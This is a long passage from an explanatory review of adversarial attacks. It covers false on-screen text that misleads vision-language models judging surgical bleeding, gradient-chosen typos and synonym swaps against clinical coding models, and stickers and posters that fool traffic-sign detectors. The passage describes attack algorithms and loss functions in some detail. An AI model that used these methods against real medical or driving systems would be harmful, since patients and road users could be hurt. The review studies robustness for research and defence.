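The team then tested bleeding more closely, using ten clips that showed it and ten that did not. False text misled models about both kinds of clip. When text falsely labelled clips as showing bleeding, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3%. Less conspicuous text also lowered accuracy, though usually by less. For o4-mini-high, a false line styled like an equipment readout lowered accuracy on the bleeding clips from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious overlay did. Small red text, a fifth of the normal size, lowered it to 73%.

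When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering, those descriptions also became less accurate under attack. They take this as evidence that the text changes how a model perceives the scene as well as its final verdict. They may be right, but a model already steered towards "no bleeding" might generate descriptions to match. Under attack, requiring the descriptions made o4-mini-high less accurate and Qwen 2.5-VL more accurate, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

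These overlays are false readings that appear to come from a legitimate instrument, and they contain no instructions. If the instrument were real, a good assistant might be right to take its readings into account. The experiment therefore measures how strongly each model favors the text over the image when the two conflict. The difference between a false reading and an instruction may not matter much to a patient, but it matters to a developer because training a model to ignore commands in images would not stop it from relying on false readings.

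Shiroshima and Takemoto tested prompt injection and transferred perturbations on the same four models, and the models ranked differently under each. Prompt injection succeeded most often against Claude 4.1 Opus (69%) and least often against MedGemma (38%), but Claude 4.1 Opus was the second most resistant to transferred perturbations. With only 18 cases, this result is tentative, but it fits the difference in mechanism between the attacks, and a model that resists one can't be assumed to resist the other.

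### Between the image file and the patient

In all of these experiments, the researchers could freely edit the model's input. Substitute models and universal patterns reduce what an attacker must know, but someone still has to deliver the altered pixels to the model. The papers suggest several ways to do this. Wang and colleagues imagine etching a pattern into the glass coverslip over a tissue sample, and Zhang and colleagues imagine compromising the connection between the surgical camera and the computer that runs the model. Neither team built what it described. None of the researchers tested the attacks against a hospital's precautions, such as a digital fingerprint that the scanner stores with each new image.

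The experiments leave out the processing that an image may undergo between the hospital's archive and the model, which could interfere with an attack even by someone with access to the archive. Bortsova and colleagues state that they assume the altered image goes directly into the network. Most of the networks here take small images, often 224 by 224 pixels, and the researchers perturbed the images at that size. A hospital stores much larger files, which its software may crop, resize or compress before passing them to the model. An attacker who knew those steps could include them in the computation, as others have done with camera angles, but none of these studies measured how much of the effect would survive.

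The experiments targeted research models, downloadable models and general-purpose assistants. No team attacked a diagnostic product on the market or used a model in routine clinical work. Each experiment ended with the model's answer, whereas in a clinic a radiologist might look at the same scan, compare it with last year's and order another test. Zhang and colleagues warn that a surgical team could easily overlook false text that resembles a normal instrument display, and conclude that human oversight of the video is not a sufficient safeguard. But a surgeon whose assistant reports no bleeding would also be looking at the bleeding. Their experiment included no surgeons, so it did not test whether a surgeon would believe the assistant.

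## Computer experiments on misspelled medical records

When a patient leaves a US hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that describes the diagnoses and treatment. Clinical coders then go through the patient's record and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for particular diagnoses and procedures. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* that the relevant codes place the hospital stay in a Diagnosis Related Group, and that each group has a payment rate based on the average resources needed to treat its patients. The main diagnosis usually has the most influence on which group is chosen.

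A wrong code can make an insurer pay too much or too little. It also stays in the data researchers use to estimate how common a disease is. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues cite an estimate that coding errors and efforts to improve coding cost the US $25 billion a year. Some errors expose a hospital to fraud claims, because a mistake can look the same as upcoding, the deliberate use of codes that bring higher payments.

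Coding a patient's record by hand takes about 25 to 43 minutes, so developers have trained models to assign the codes from the discharge summary. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Raja and Tuwani, 2020) tested whether a few well-chosen typos could make such a model assign the wrong codes.

### The data and the model

Raja and Tuwani used MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from critical-care patients at a Boston hospital. Human coders had given these patients 8,921 codes from ICD-9, the version that US hospitals used before ICD-10. Raja and Tuwani kept only the 50 most frequent codes. They reasoned that rare codes would be too easy to attack, since a model learns a rare code from a handful of keywords that an attacker could add or delete. They trained the model on 8,067 summaries and attacked 1,725 others, with an average length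 of about 1,400 words.

The model is a convolutional network for text. Each word in its vocabulary has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. Filters slide along the summary a few words at a time, and each filter produces a high output where the words match a pattern it has learned. The network then applies max pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest output across the summary, and uses these maxima to score the 50 codes. Raja and Tuwani also trained a network that weighs different parts of the text separately for each code, but they didn't attack it because it was slower and less accurate.

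The accuracy measure was top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-scoring codes that the human coders had also assigned. A summary with only two of the 50 codes can't score above 0.4. The average before the attack was 0.62, or about three correct codes out of five.

### The typo search

The attack builds up its typos one at a time:

1. Run the summary through the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector.
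2. Choose the word with the largest gradient, leaving out words that already contain a typo.
3. Generate every possible typo of that word by inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing one with a neighbouring key on the keyboard. The word "hike" could become "hlike", "hke", "hkie" or "hoke".
4. Run each misspelled version of the summary through the model, and keep the typo that lowers top-5 precision the most.
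5. Repeat from step 1 with the altered summary until the number of typos reaches the budget.

The gradient only helps choose which word to misspell, so the search has to try every typo of that word. A 12-letter word has a few hundred if any letter may be inserted anywhere. Even so, attacking all 1,725 summaries took only 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor that was already old at the time, or 17 to 33 seconds per summary.

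For comparison, Raja and Tuwani ran the same search but chose the words at random in step 2. The table gives the average top-5 precision.

| How the words were chosen | No typos | 10 typos | 20 typos | 30 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

With typos in 30 words selected using the gradient, about 2% of the words, the number of correct codes in the model's top five fell from three to fewer than two. The drop was more than four times as large as with randomly selected words. The gap widened as the number of typos increased, because each additional ten typos did roughly as much damage as the previous ten with gradient-based selection, but less and less with random selection.

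Raja and Tuwani treat the random version as a simulation of ordinary typing mistakes and conclude that the model is somewhat robust to them. The simulation is rough. It chooses words at random, but step 4 still picks the most damaging typo for each word, which makes accidental typos look more harmful than they are. Choosing words at random has the opposite effect, because doctors are much more likely to misspell "cholecystectomy" than "was", and the long medical words tend to be the ones that matter for the codes. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

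### How "tracheostomy" became "tacheostomy"

In one patient's summary, ten typos lowered top-5 precision from 0.8 to 0.2. The patient had had a tracheostomy, an opening cut into the windpipe for a breathing tube, and the attack changed "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy" in two places.

Before the attack, the model's top five codes were for pneumonia, a Sengstaken tube (used to stop bleeding in the gullet), mechanical ventilation, a catheter in a vein and a catheter in an artery. Afterwards, pneumonia and the Sengstaken tube remained, but codes for fluid around the lungs and two kinds of anaemia had replaced the other three. Judging by the precision figures, all three lost codes were correct and all three new ones were wrong.

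It makes sense that ventilation dropped out, since patients with a tracheostomy tube have often been on a ventilator. But the misspelling of "tracheostomy" can't account for the whole change. The passages that Raja and Tuwani print also contain "ttube" and "pneumothroax", and the budget allowed more typos elsewhere in the summary. They chose their examples from the summaries where the codes changed most, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is far from typical, and the average fall with ten typos was 0.07.

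The link between the misspelled words and the lost codes is clearer in another summary. The patient had had a heart bypass, and all of the model's top five codes were correct. The attack was allowed up to 20 typos. Among other changes, it turned "cabg" (the usual abbreviation for the operation) into "cbg", "hypertension" into "hypertnesion" and "hyperlipidemia" into "hyperlipiddemia". The codes for the bypass, high blood pressure and high blood fats all disappeared from the top five, and precision fell to 0.2.

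### Why one missing letter matters so much

The model's vocabulary contains only words that occur at least three times in the training summaries. Raja and Tuwani replaced all other words with the same placeholder, "UNK", short for "unknown". Training linked the vector for "tracheostomy" to certain codes. The misspelling "tacheostomy" is almost certainly not in the vocabulary, so the model receives "UNK" instead. It cannot detect the similarity between the two spellings, so it loses the word's evidence for those codes.

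Nearly all of the few hundred typos in step 3 therefore give the model exactly the same input. The exceptions are typos that form another known word, such as "fees" for "feeds" in one altered summary, and misspellings common enough to be in the vocabulary. Against this kind of model, the attacker's choice of which words to misspell matters far more than how they are misspelled.

In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022) trained a convolutional network to sort pathology reports into 25 types of cancer, then misspelled "breast", "sarcoma", "leukemia" and "lymphoma" wherever they appeared. They tried swapping neighbouring letters, deleting one letter, shuffling all the letters, and shuffling all but the first and last. The network classified 96.2% of the original reports correctly, and 92.3% with each kind of misspelling. Those four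 scores were identical to four decimal places, as one would expect if the network treated every misspelling as the same unknown word.

Max pooling probably makes the effect stronger and less predictable. Because the network keeps only the best match for each filter, a code may depend on a few words out of 1,400, and random typos will usually miss them. But if a key word appears several times, a correctly spelled copy can supply the same evidence, so the attacker may have to misspell every copy, which may be why the misspelling "tacheostomy" appears twice.

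An unknown word can only take evidence away, but wrong codes still enter the top five because the list always contains five codes. Many automated coding systems instead assign every code whose probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5. Under that rule, some of the altered summaries might have lost correct codes without gaining any false ones. Top-5 precision can't distinguish losing a correct code from gaining a false one, although the two would affect a hospital's bill differently.

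### Models that split words into pieces

Most language models developed since 2018 use subword tokenisation instead of a fixed list of whole words. This keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces called tokens. A model that has never encountered "tacheostomy" might receive it as "ta", "che" and "ostomy", and the last piece still suggests a surgical opening. A misspelling no longer makes the whole word unrecognisable, so it seems such models should be harder to fool.

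Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found the opposite. They attacked models that classify one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, changing letters inside words but never the first or last letter. One chosen change to a review lowered the accuracy of a whole-word network from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of BERT, a widely used language model with subword tokens, from 90.3% to 45.8%. They explain that a whole-word model turns almost every typo into the same unknown word, which gives the attacker one option per word. A subword model receives a different sequence of tokens for each typo, so the attacker can try them all and keep the most damaging one.

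A single letter matters more in a one-sentence review than in a long discharge summary that mentions the same operation five times, so the result is weak evidence of how many typos an attacker would need against a subword model for ICD coding. But it shows that splitting words into pieces doesn't by itself protect a model, as Raja and Tuwani had also predicted.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenisers. The model that processed text byte by byte, which in English is roughly letter by letter, was among the most robust to spelling variations, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had found letter-based models to be among the weakest. The results most likely differ because *TokSuite* gave every model the same fixed set of realistic variations, written by native speakers, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for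 the worst typo for each model. A model can cope well with typical misspellings and still have a few that it handles very badly.

Large language models may also rebuild words from their fragments. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when researchers split every word into single characters, the models reconstructed the words internally and relied on them for later reasoning. That experiment kept every letter correct and in order, so it is only indirect evidence about typos.

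### Limits of the ICD-coding experiment

Raja and Tuwani call their results preliminary. They attacked one network, whose design was already several years old, and they had full access to its gradients. They didn't test whether the same typos would fool another model. The 50 codes are also a small part of the real task. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues calculated that these codes make up 34% of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no hospital stay has all of its codes among them.

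On some summaries, the attack made the model more accurate. In one, precision rose from 0.2 to 0.8 after typos that included "ttube fees" for "tube feeds" and "nutritin" for "nutrition". The model had wrongly listed tube feeding among its top codes, and the typos probably removed the evidence for it, which made room for correct codes. As printed, the algorithm accepts the best typo in every round, even if that typo doesn't lower precision. Raja and Tuwani say they ran out of time to fix this and that a corrected version would do more damage. Top-5 precision is also a coarse guide for the search because it changes in steps of 0.2 and doesn't register a typo that almost pushes a code out of the list. A search guided by the codes' probabilities would probably be stronger.

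They also claim that clinical language models are more susceptible to adversarial examples than ordinary ones, because doctors write in a hurry and their notes are full of typos and odd abbreviations, but they did not compare the two. Clinical models could instead be less susceptible, since a model trained on messy notes has had more chances to learn common misspellings. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), ordinary noise lowered the scores of a BERT model trained on hospital notes by roughly 5 to 13 points on four clinical tasks, but that doesn't show that clinical models are worse than others.

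### Synonyms and other replacements

A spelling checker can flag "tacheostomy", so other researchers have replaced words with other correctly spelled words. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) did this in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, often called the MATCH study after the defence it proposes. They attacked ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, which they used to predict from a MIMIC-III discharge summary whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

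Their main attack, Text-FGM, works on word vectors. If v is the vector of the chosen word and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, the attacker computes

v′ = v + ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

and then substitutes the real word whose vector is closest to v′. The attack treats the word as if it were a set of pixels, then rounds the result to something that exists in the language. The researchers altered one word at a time, starting with the most important. They also tried DeepWordBug, which introduces typos and needs no gradients, only the model's outputs.

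With 8% of the words changed, Text-FGM succeeded almost 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.483 when the attacker could change 4% of the words, to 0.450 at 8% and to 0.407 at 16%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because reversing 80% of the correct predictions would have reduced accuracy at 8% to about 0.13. The study doesn't define what counts as an attempt, and the accuracy figures may include some unaltered summaries. The limit on changes is also much higher than Raja and Tuwani's. In a 1,400-word summary, 8% is 112 words.

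Wang, Park and colleagues describe the altered texts as indistinguishable to people, but no clinicians checked them. This is a more serious problem for word replacement than for typos, because words with similar vectors often have related but different meanings. If "increased" becomes "decreased", the changed prediction may be correct.

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) used medical dictionaries to try to preserve the meaning of the text it altered. The texts were sentences and tweets, not hospital records, and the model had to decide whether each one mentioned a harmful effect of a drug. The attacker could query the model for its probabilities but had no access to its gradients. The attack finds the important words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It then tries synonyms, using standard names for drugs and diseases and another language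 model's suggestions for other words. If no synonym works, it tries typos, and then it writes out numbers as words. In one sentence, "clozapine" became "Clozapinum" and "schizophrenia" became "dementia Praecox", an obsolete name for the same illness. An earlier general-purpose attack had replaced "clozapine" with "hydrochloride", which is a different substance.

The table gives accuracy before and after Mondal's attack. It changed between 5% and 23% of the words, depending on the model and dataset.

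| Model | Tweets | Medical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HAN (an older network) | 0.80 → 0.36 | 0.83 → 0.31 |
| BERT | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.85 → 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 → 0.57 | 0.86 → 0.70 |
| SciBERT | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.50 |
| BioBERT | 0.86 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.45 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.50 |

These results give at best partial support to Raja and Tuwani's claim that medical models are more fragile. SciBERT and BioBERT, trained on scientific and biomedical text, lost more accuracy than ordinary BERT. Mondal suggests that familiarity with the vocabulary made them more sensitive to small changes in it. But ClinicalBERT, the model closest to hospital records, lost slightly less accuracy than BERT on tweets and the same amount on medical sentences.

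Mondal tested each kind of change separately on two of the models. Swapping letters lowered accuracy by 38 points on average, about as much as substituting carefully chosen synonyms (35 points), though human raters found the typos less natural.

### Planted words and repeated notes

Adding evidence can do far more damage than removing it. Fatehi and colleagues added the word "breast" to the end of every pathology report. One copy lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 80.0%, three copies to 23.4%, and five to 14.9%. Twenty copies did no more harm than five, as expected from a network that processes up to five words at a time and keeps only the strongest match. When they replaced every cancer name in the reports with "breast", accuracy was 37.7%.

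Adding copies of a category name to the end of a report, unlike adding a typo, lets an attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. The attacker needs only the names of the categories, not gradients or queries. "Sarcoma" and "lymphoma" were much less effective, with accuracy still at 75.9% and 79.3% after three copies. Anyone who reads to the end of the report will see "breast breast breast", so the attack barely qualifies as an adversarial perturbation and would mainly threaten a system whose input nobody reads.

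*"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* (2022) found that adding duplicates of a patient's existing notes could turn correct predictions into wrong ones, even though every sentence in the altered record was genuine and correctly spelled. Doctors often copy earlier notes into new ones, so a duplicate would not look strange. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (2021) studied one US medical centre and found that in 38 of 46 specialties, more than half of the typical note in 2018 was identical to the patient's previous one.

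Whether duplication works should depend on the model's design. A network with max pooling, such as Raja and Tuwani's, should give almost the same output for one copy of a note as for two, because the strongest match for each filter stays the same. A model that averages over the text or cuts it off at a fixed length lacks this protection.

### Language models as medical coders

Developers now use large language models for ICD coding. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built a system of several models that work together, follow the official coding guidelines and cover all of ICD-10, which has more than 70,000 codes. The system achieved the best results yet on rare diagnoses, but older types of classifier were still better on frequent ones. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) found that further training makes language models much better at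 the task than instructions alone.

Automated coding systems still make many mistakes without any attack. *LearnActCoder* (September 2026) reported results on 1,000 MIMIC-III notes with the full set of ICD-9 codes. On average, 44% of the codes the system assigned to a note were correct, and it found 46% of the codes human coders had assigned. Some disagreements come from codes that the discharge summary doesn't support, so no system working from the summary alone could get them right.

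There is very little research on attacking these systems through spelling. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used invisible characters or typos chosen to cause errors against a language model that assigns ICD codes or classifies hospital records. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) instead changed the instructions and training data of medical language models. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) added the same four kinds of typo as Raja and Tuwani to medical questions, but at random. *CLINIC* (2025) includes misspelled medical terms in its tests, but another language model wrote them, and the study did not search for the most damaging ones. Its tests also insert negations and swap one medical term for another, which can change the correct answer.

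The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, tested large language models with almost the same search that Raja and Tuwani used. The search finds the words with the largest gradients, samples a batch of typos for them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 43.7% to 27.1% with four typos chosen this way and to 19.2% with eight. Four random typos lowered it only to 39.2%.

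Typos computed on Mistral-7B also lowered the accuracy of the larger Vicuna-33B on the same problems, from 38.2% to 26.4%, while random typos lowered it to 37.4%. The difference that Raja and Tuwani had found between chosen and accidental typos therefore persisted with subword tokens and a much larger model.

It's hard to say how far this applies to medical coding in 2026. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models keep more of their accuracy when the text contains typos. Also, a mathematics problem is a few sentences long, and one misunderstood word can ruin the answer, whereas a discharge summary usually repeats its main facts. A current model would very probably understand "tacheostomy". An attacker would have to find typos in important words that the model doesn't understand,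 and misspell those words in enough of the places where they appear.

Look-alike characters might suit an attacker better than typos. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so a reader would see "tracheostomy" spelled correctly while the model received different tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues included such substitutions among their spelling variations. They found that all 14 models struggled with text in special Unicode styles, such as circled letters, but these were small research models answering general-knowledge questions. If a hospital printed and rescanned a document, the scanning software would most likely turn the Cyrillic letter back into an ordinary "a", and the attack would fail.

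## Road experiments with altered traffic signs

An attacker who alters a road sign has only indirect control over the images the model receives, because a moving camera captures the sign many times a second, each time from a slightly different place. Misspelling a word in a medical record gives the attacker control over the exact characters the model receives, at least until someone prints and rescans the page.

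To test whether a perturbation still works when captured by a camera, researchers have altered real or printed signs, photographed or filmed them, and run recognition models on the resulting images. In the experiments described here, the models did not control a real car.

### How a perturbation gets lost on the way to the camera

Distance alone can remove a fine perturbation from a camera's image of a sign. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. A large US stop sign, 30 inches (76 cm) across, is then about 127 pixels wide at 10 metres and about 32 at 40 metres. Each pixel in the distant picture covers the same part of the sign as 16 pixels in the near one and records roughly their average. If the perturbation raises some of those 16 values and lowers others, the changes nearly cancel out.

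The remaining pattern looks narrower from the side, and sun or shade changes its colours. Eykholt and colleagues listed other obstacles for the attacker, including imperfect printing and a background the attacker can't alter.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how distance affects attacks on YOLO, an object detector that finds and names the objects in a scene. They computed perturbations for 100 photographs of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With an iterative attack much like PGD, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of unaltered prints. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The perturbation made almost no difference at that distance, but YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered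 prints.

Lu and colleagues then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames, so a perturbation that works only within a narrow range of distances would pose little danger. They left open whether anyone could build one that works from most distances and angles.

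Their attacks were a weak test of that question because they computed each perturbation for a single photograph, without favouring patterns that survive a change of view. One of their own results was also evidence against their conclusion. Some perturbations computed on a traffic-sign classifier had a coarser pattern and worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 7% of the signs with these perturbations, compared with 30% of the unaltered prints.

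### The Robust Physical Perturbations method

Later in the same month, Eykholt and colleagues released the first version of their sticker study. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, is a white-box attack that searches for a single pattern that works in many different views. It looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), ŷ) ]

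The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image. Multiplying δ by M removes the perturbation everywhere except where the attacker plans to put a sticker, so the attack does not alter the background.

The first term measures the size of the perturbation inside the mask. With p = 1 it adds up the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it takes the square root of the sum of their squares. λ sets the weight of this term relative to the others. A larger λ gives a subtler pattern but leaves the attack less freedom.

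NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed glasses. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to every colour the printer can produce. The score is the sum of these products. If a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a nearly black 0.1 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Pure black and white score zero, so the search moves towards colours that will print correctly.

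In the last term, L is the loss for the label the attacker wants, ŷ, so a low value means the model gives that wrong label a high probability. E is the average over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in different light, and others are synthetic variations with changed brightness, cropping or shape. The function Tᵢ rotates and resizes the perturbation to match the sign in each picture. Averaging over pictures is the same idea as expectation over transformation, except that the pictures include real photographs. The team added these because they thought purely synthetic changes could miss physical effects.

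The team chose the mask in two stages. They first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and used p = 1, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. The changes were concentrated in the areas where the classifier was most easily misled. They then placed sticker-shaped masks over those areas and ran the search again with p = 2. They shaped the masks to look like graffiti, since people are used to graffiti on signs and tend to ignore it.

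### Laboratory and drive-by results

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguished 17 common US signs and got 91% of its test images right. GTSRB-CNN used a design known to do well on German signs. The team had only US signs for their experiments, so they replaced the German stop signs in its data with US ones. GTSRB-CNN got 95.7% of its test images right.

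The stationary test used photographs of each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, a smartphone mounted on a car started filming about 250 feet from the sign as the car drove straight towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. Each photograph or sampled frame counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if the classifier gave it the chosen wrong label and correctly labelled the matching picture of an unaltered sign.

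| Alteration | Classifier | Wrong label sought | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster like a faded stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
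| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not tested |

Each success rate comes from 15 photographs, one per position, so 80% means 12 successes. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stickered stop sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign. From 40 feet, the figures were 68% and 14%. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers failed five times, always within 10 feet of the sign. Unlike the fine patterns of Lu and colleagues, these coarse patterns worked at least as well from far away as from close up.

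The stickers in this experiment were large black and white blocks, plainly visible in every photograph, and the team hoped people would dismiss them as graffiti. The team trained its own models for the study. A person drove the car, a phone in it recorded the footage, and the classifiers processed that footage separately. People often retell the experiment inaccurately, as a self-driving car that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of changes nobody could see.

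The classifiers' task was also easier than that of a car's vision system, because someone had already found the sign in each picture and cropped the image around it by hand to match the pictures used in the search. When the team cropped the images more loosely at random, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They produced some wrong label 90% of the time on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN, so the loose cropping mainly reduced the attacker's control over which error the model made.

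### The dispute over detectors

The next objection was mainly about the cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower but more accurate detector, on Eykholt's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as the real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. Eykholt's classifiers received pictures cropped tightly around the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so they were never exposed to the full range of views. Those pictures were also only 32 by 32 pixels. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and does so imprecisely, so the pattern's position in the box varies. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings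 as evidence.

These are good reasons to distrust a result from a cropped image. The test itself is weaker evidence about detectors, because the stickers were computed on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Running them on YOLO was a transfer attack between very different models, and such attacks often fail anyway. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune.

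Both groups had produced counterexamples by December. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt's group reported new stickers, computed for a detector, that kept YOLO from finding a stop sign until the camera was close to it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), the sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry succeeded with patterns computed from frames of 12 videos of stop signs, which they printed and stuck over a real sign.

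Two of the three patterns that Lu and colleagues tested on the road had little effect, and Faster R-CNN detected the altered signs about as often as an ordinary sign nearby. The third pattern changed the sign's appearance drastically. Against a background of trees, Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 13 of 77 frames, compared with 71 of 77 for the ordinary sign. Against the sky, the difference was much smaller, with the altered sign detected in 65 of 132 frames and the ordinary sign in 80 of 128. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign mostly failed. Lu and colleagues concluded that fooling a detector takes large changes, and that the step of drawing a box around the sign acts as a natural defence.

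They also suggested that faint perturbations rely on many tiny effects adding up, which is easy to disrupt, while conspicuous ones contain shapes that the model recognises. When they halved the resolution of an image and enlarged it again, Faster R-CNN once more detected all ten stop signs with faint perturbations made for one image, but only 8 of 110 with the first of the large patterns. This fits the earlier finding that coarse patterns lose less of their effect with distance than fine ones.

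### Hiding a sign from a detector

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their method to the YOLO v2 detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so it could report a stop sign in any of 1,805 boxes. For a hiding attack, which makes a real sign go undetected, the attacker has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in every box, so the new loss was the highest such probability in the image. The search also moved and rotated the sign at random, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position in the picture. It also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further away.

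The team filmed several seconds of video for each test, starting 30 feet from the sign. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector failed to find the sign. The team computed the patterns using YOLO v2, so the attacks on Faster R-CNN are transfer attacks.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
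| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These rates count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. The Faster R-CNN program also reported an object only when it was at least 80% confident, and such a strict threshold makes a sign easier to hide. In the outdoor sticker test, YOLO still found the sign in 84 of 230 frames, so a car that braked after a few clear detections would have stopped, although one that went by majority vote would have ignored the sign.

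In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) dealt with the first two problems by placing an ordinary stop sign next to the altered one and using a lower threshold of 30%. They attacked Faster R-CNN with posters that changed all the red areas of the sign but not the white letters. Then they drove towards both signs in a car park at 5 to 15 miles an hour, filming from about 200 feet away.

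The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised a poster designed to be detected as a person as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, called it a person in 190 and detected nothing in the other 214. It never recognised a poster aimed at "sports ball" as a stop sign in 445 frames, or a poster with no target label in 367. These runs are the clearest evidence against the claim that a moving camera defeats such attacks, at least for a white-box attacker who can cover the whole sign.

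The posters were conspicuous, and the team's subtler versions did much worse. In photographs taken indoors from 15 positions, the strong "person" poster kept the detector from labelling it a stop sign 93% of the time, and the weak one 13%. The posters also transferred badly to other detectors. Of seven others the team tested, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the poster with no particular target.

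Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 metres with stickers covering 20% to 25% of the sign. When designing the stickers, they pasted the sign onto backgrounds where stop signs usually appear, since detectors learn to expect objects in familiar surroundings. For a car approaching head-on, using these backgrounds raised the share of frames in which YOLO v3 failed to detect the sign from 31% to 53%. Disrupting the network's internal features as well as its final output raised it to 60%.

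Zhao and colleagues also tested appearing attacks, which make a system report a sign that isn't there. They combined a long-range pattern and a short-range pattern in a single poster. Hiding attacks worked better at a distance, with an average success rate of 89% between 20 and 25 metres and 70% between 10 and 15. Appearing attacks worked better close up, succeeding more than 98% of the time between 5 and 10 metres on a cloudy day. A detector gets a more detailed image as it approaches, which helps it pick up both real signs and patterns that imitate them.

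The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that most of these early detector attacks are limited because they targeted general-purpose models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only traffic sign with its own label. These models could miss a stop sign or mistake it for a ball, but they could not mistake it for a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a car maker would have little reason to use a model that detects sports balls.

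### Shadows, projectors and infrared lasers

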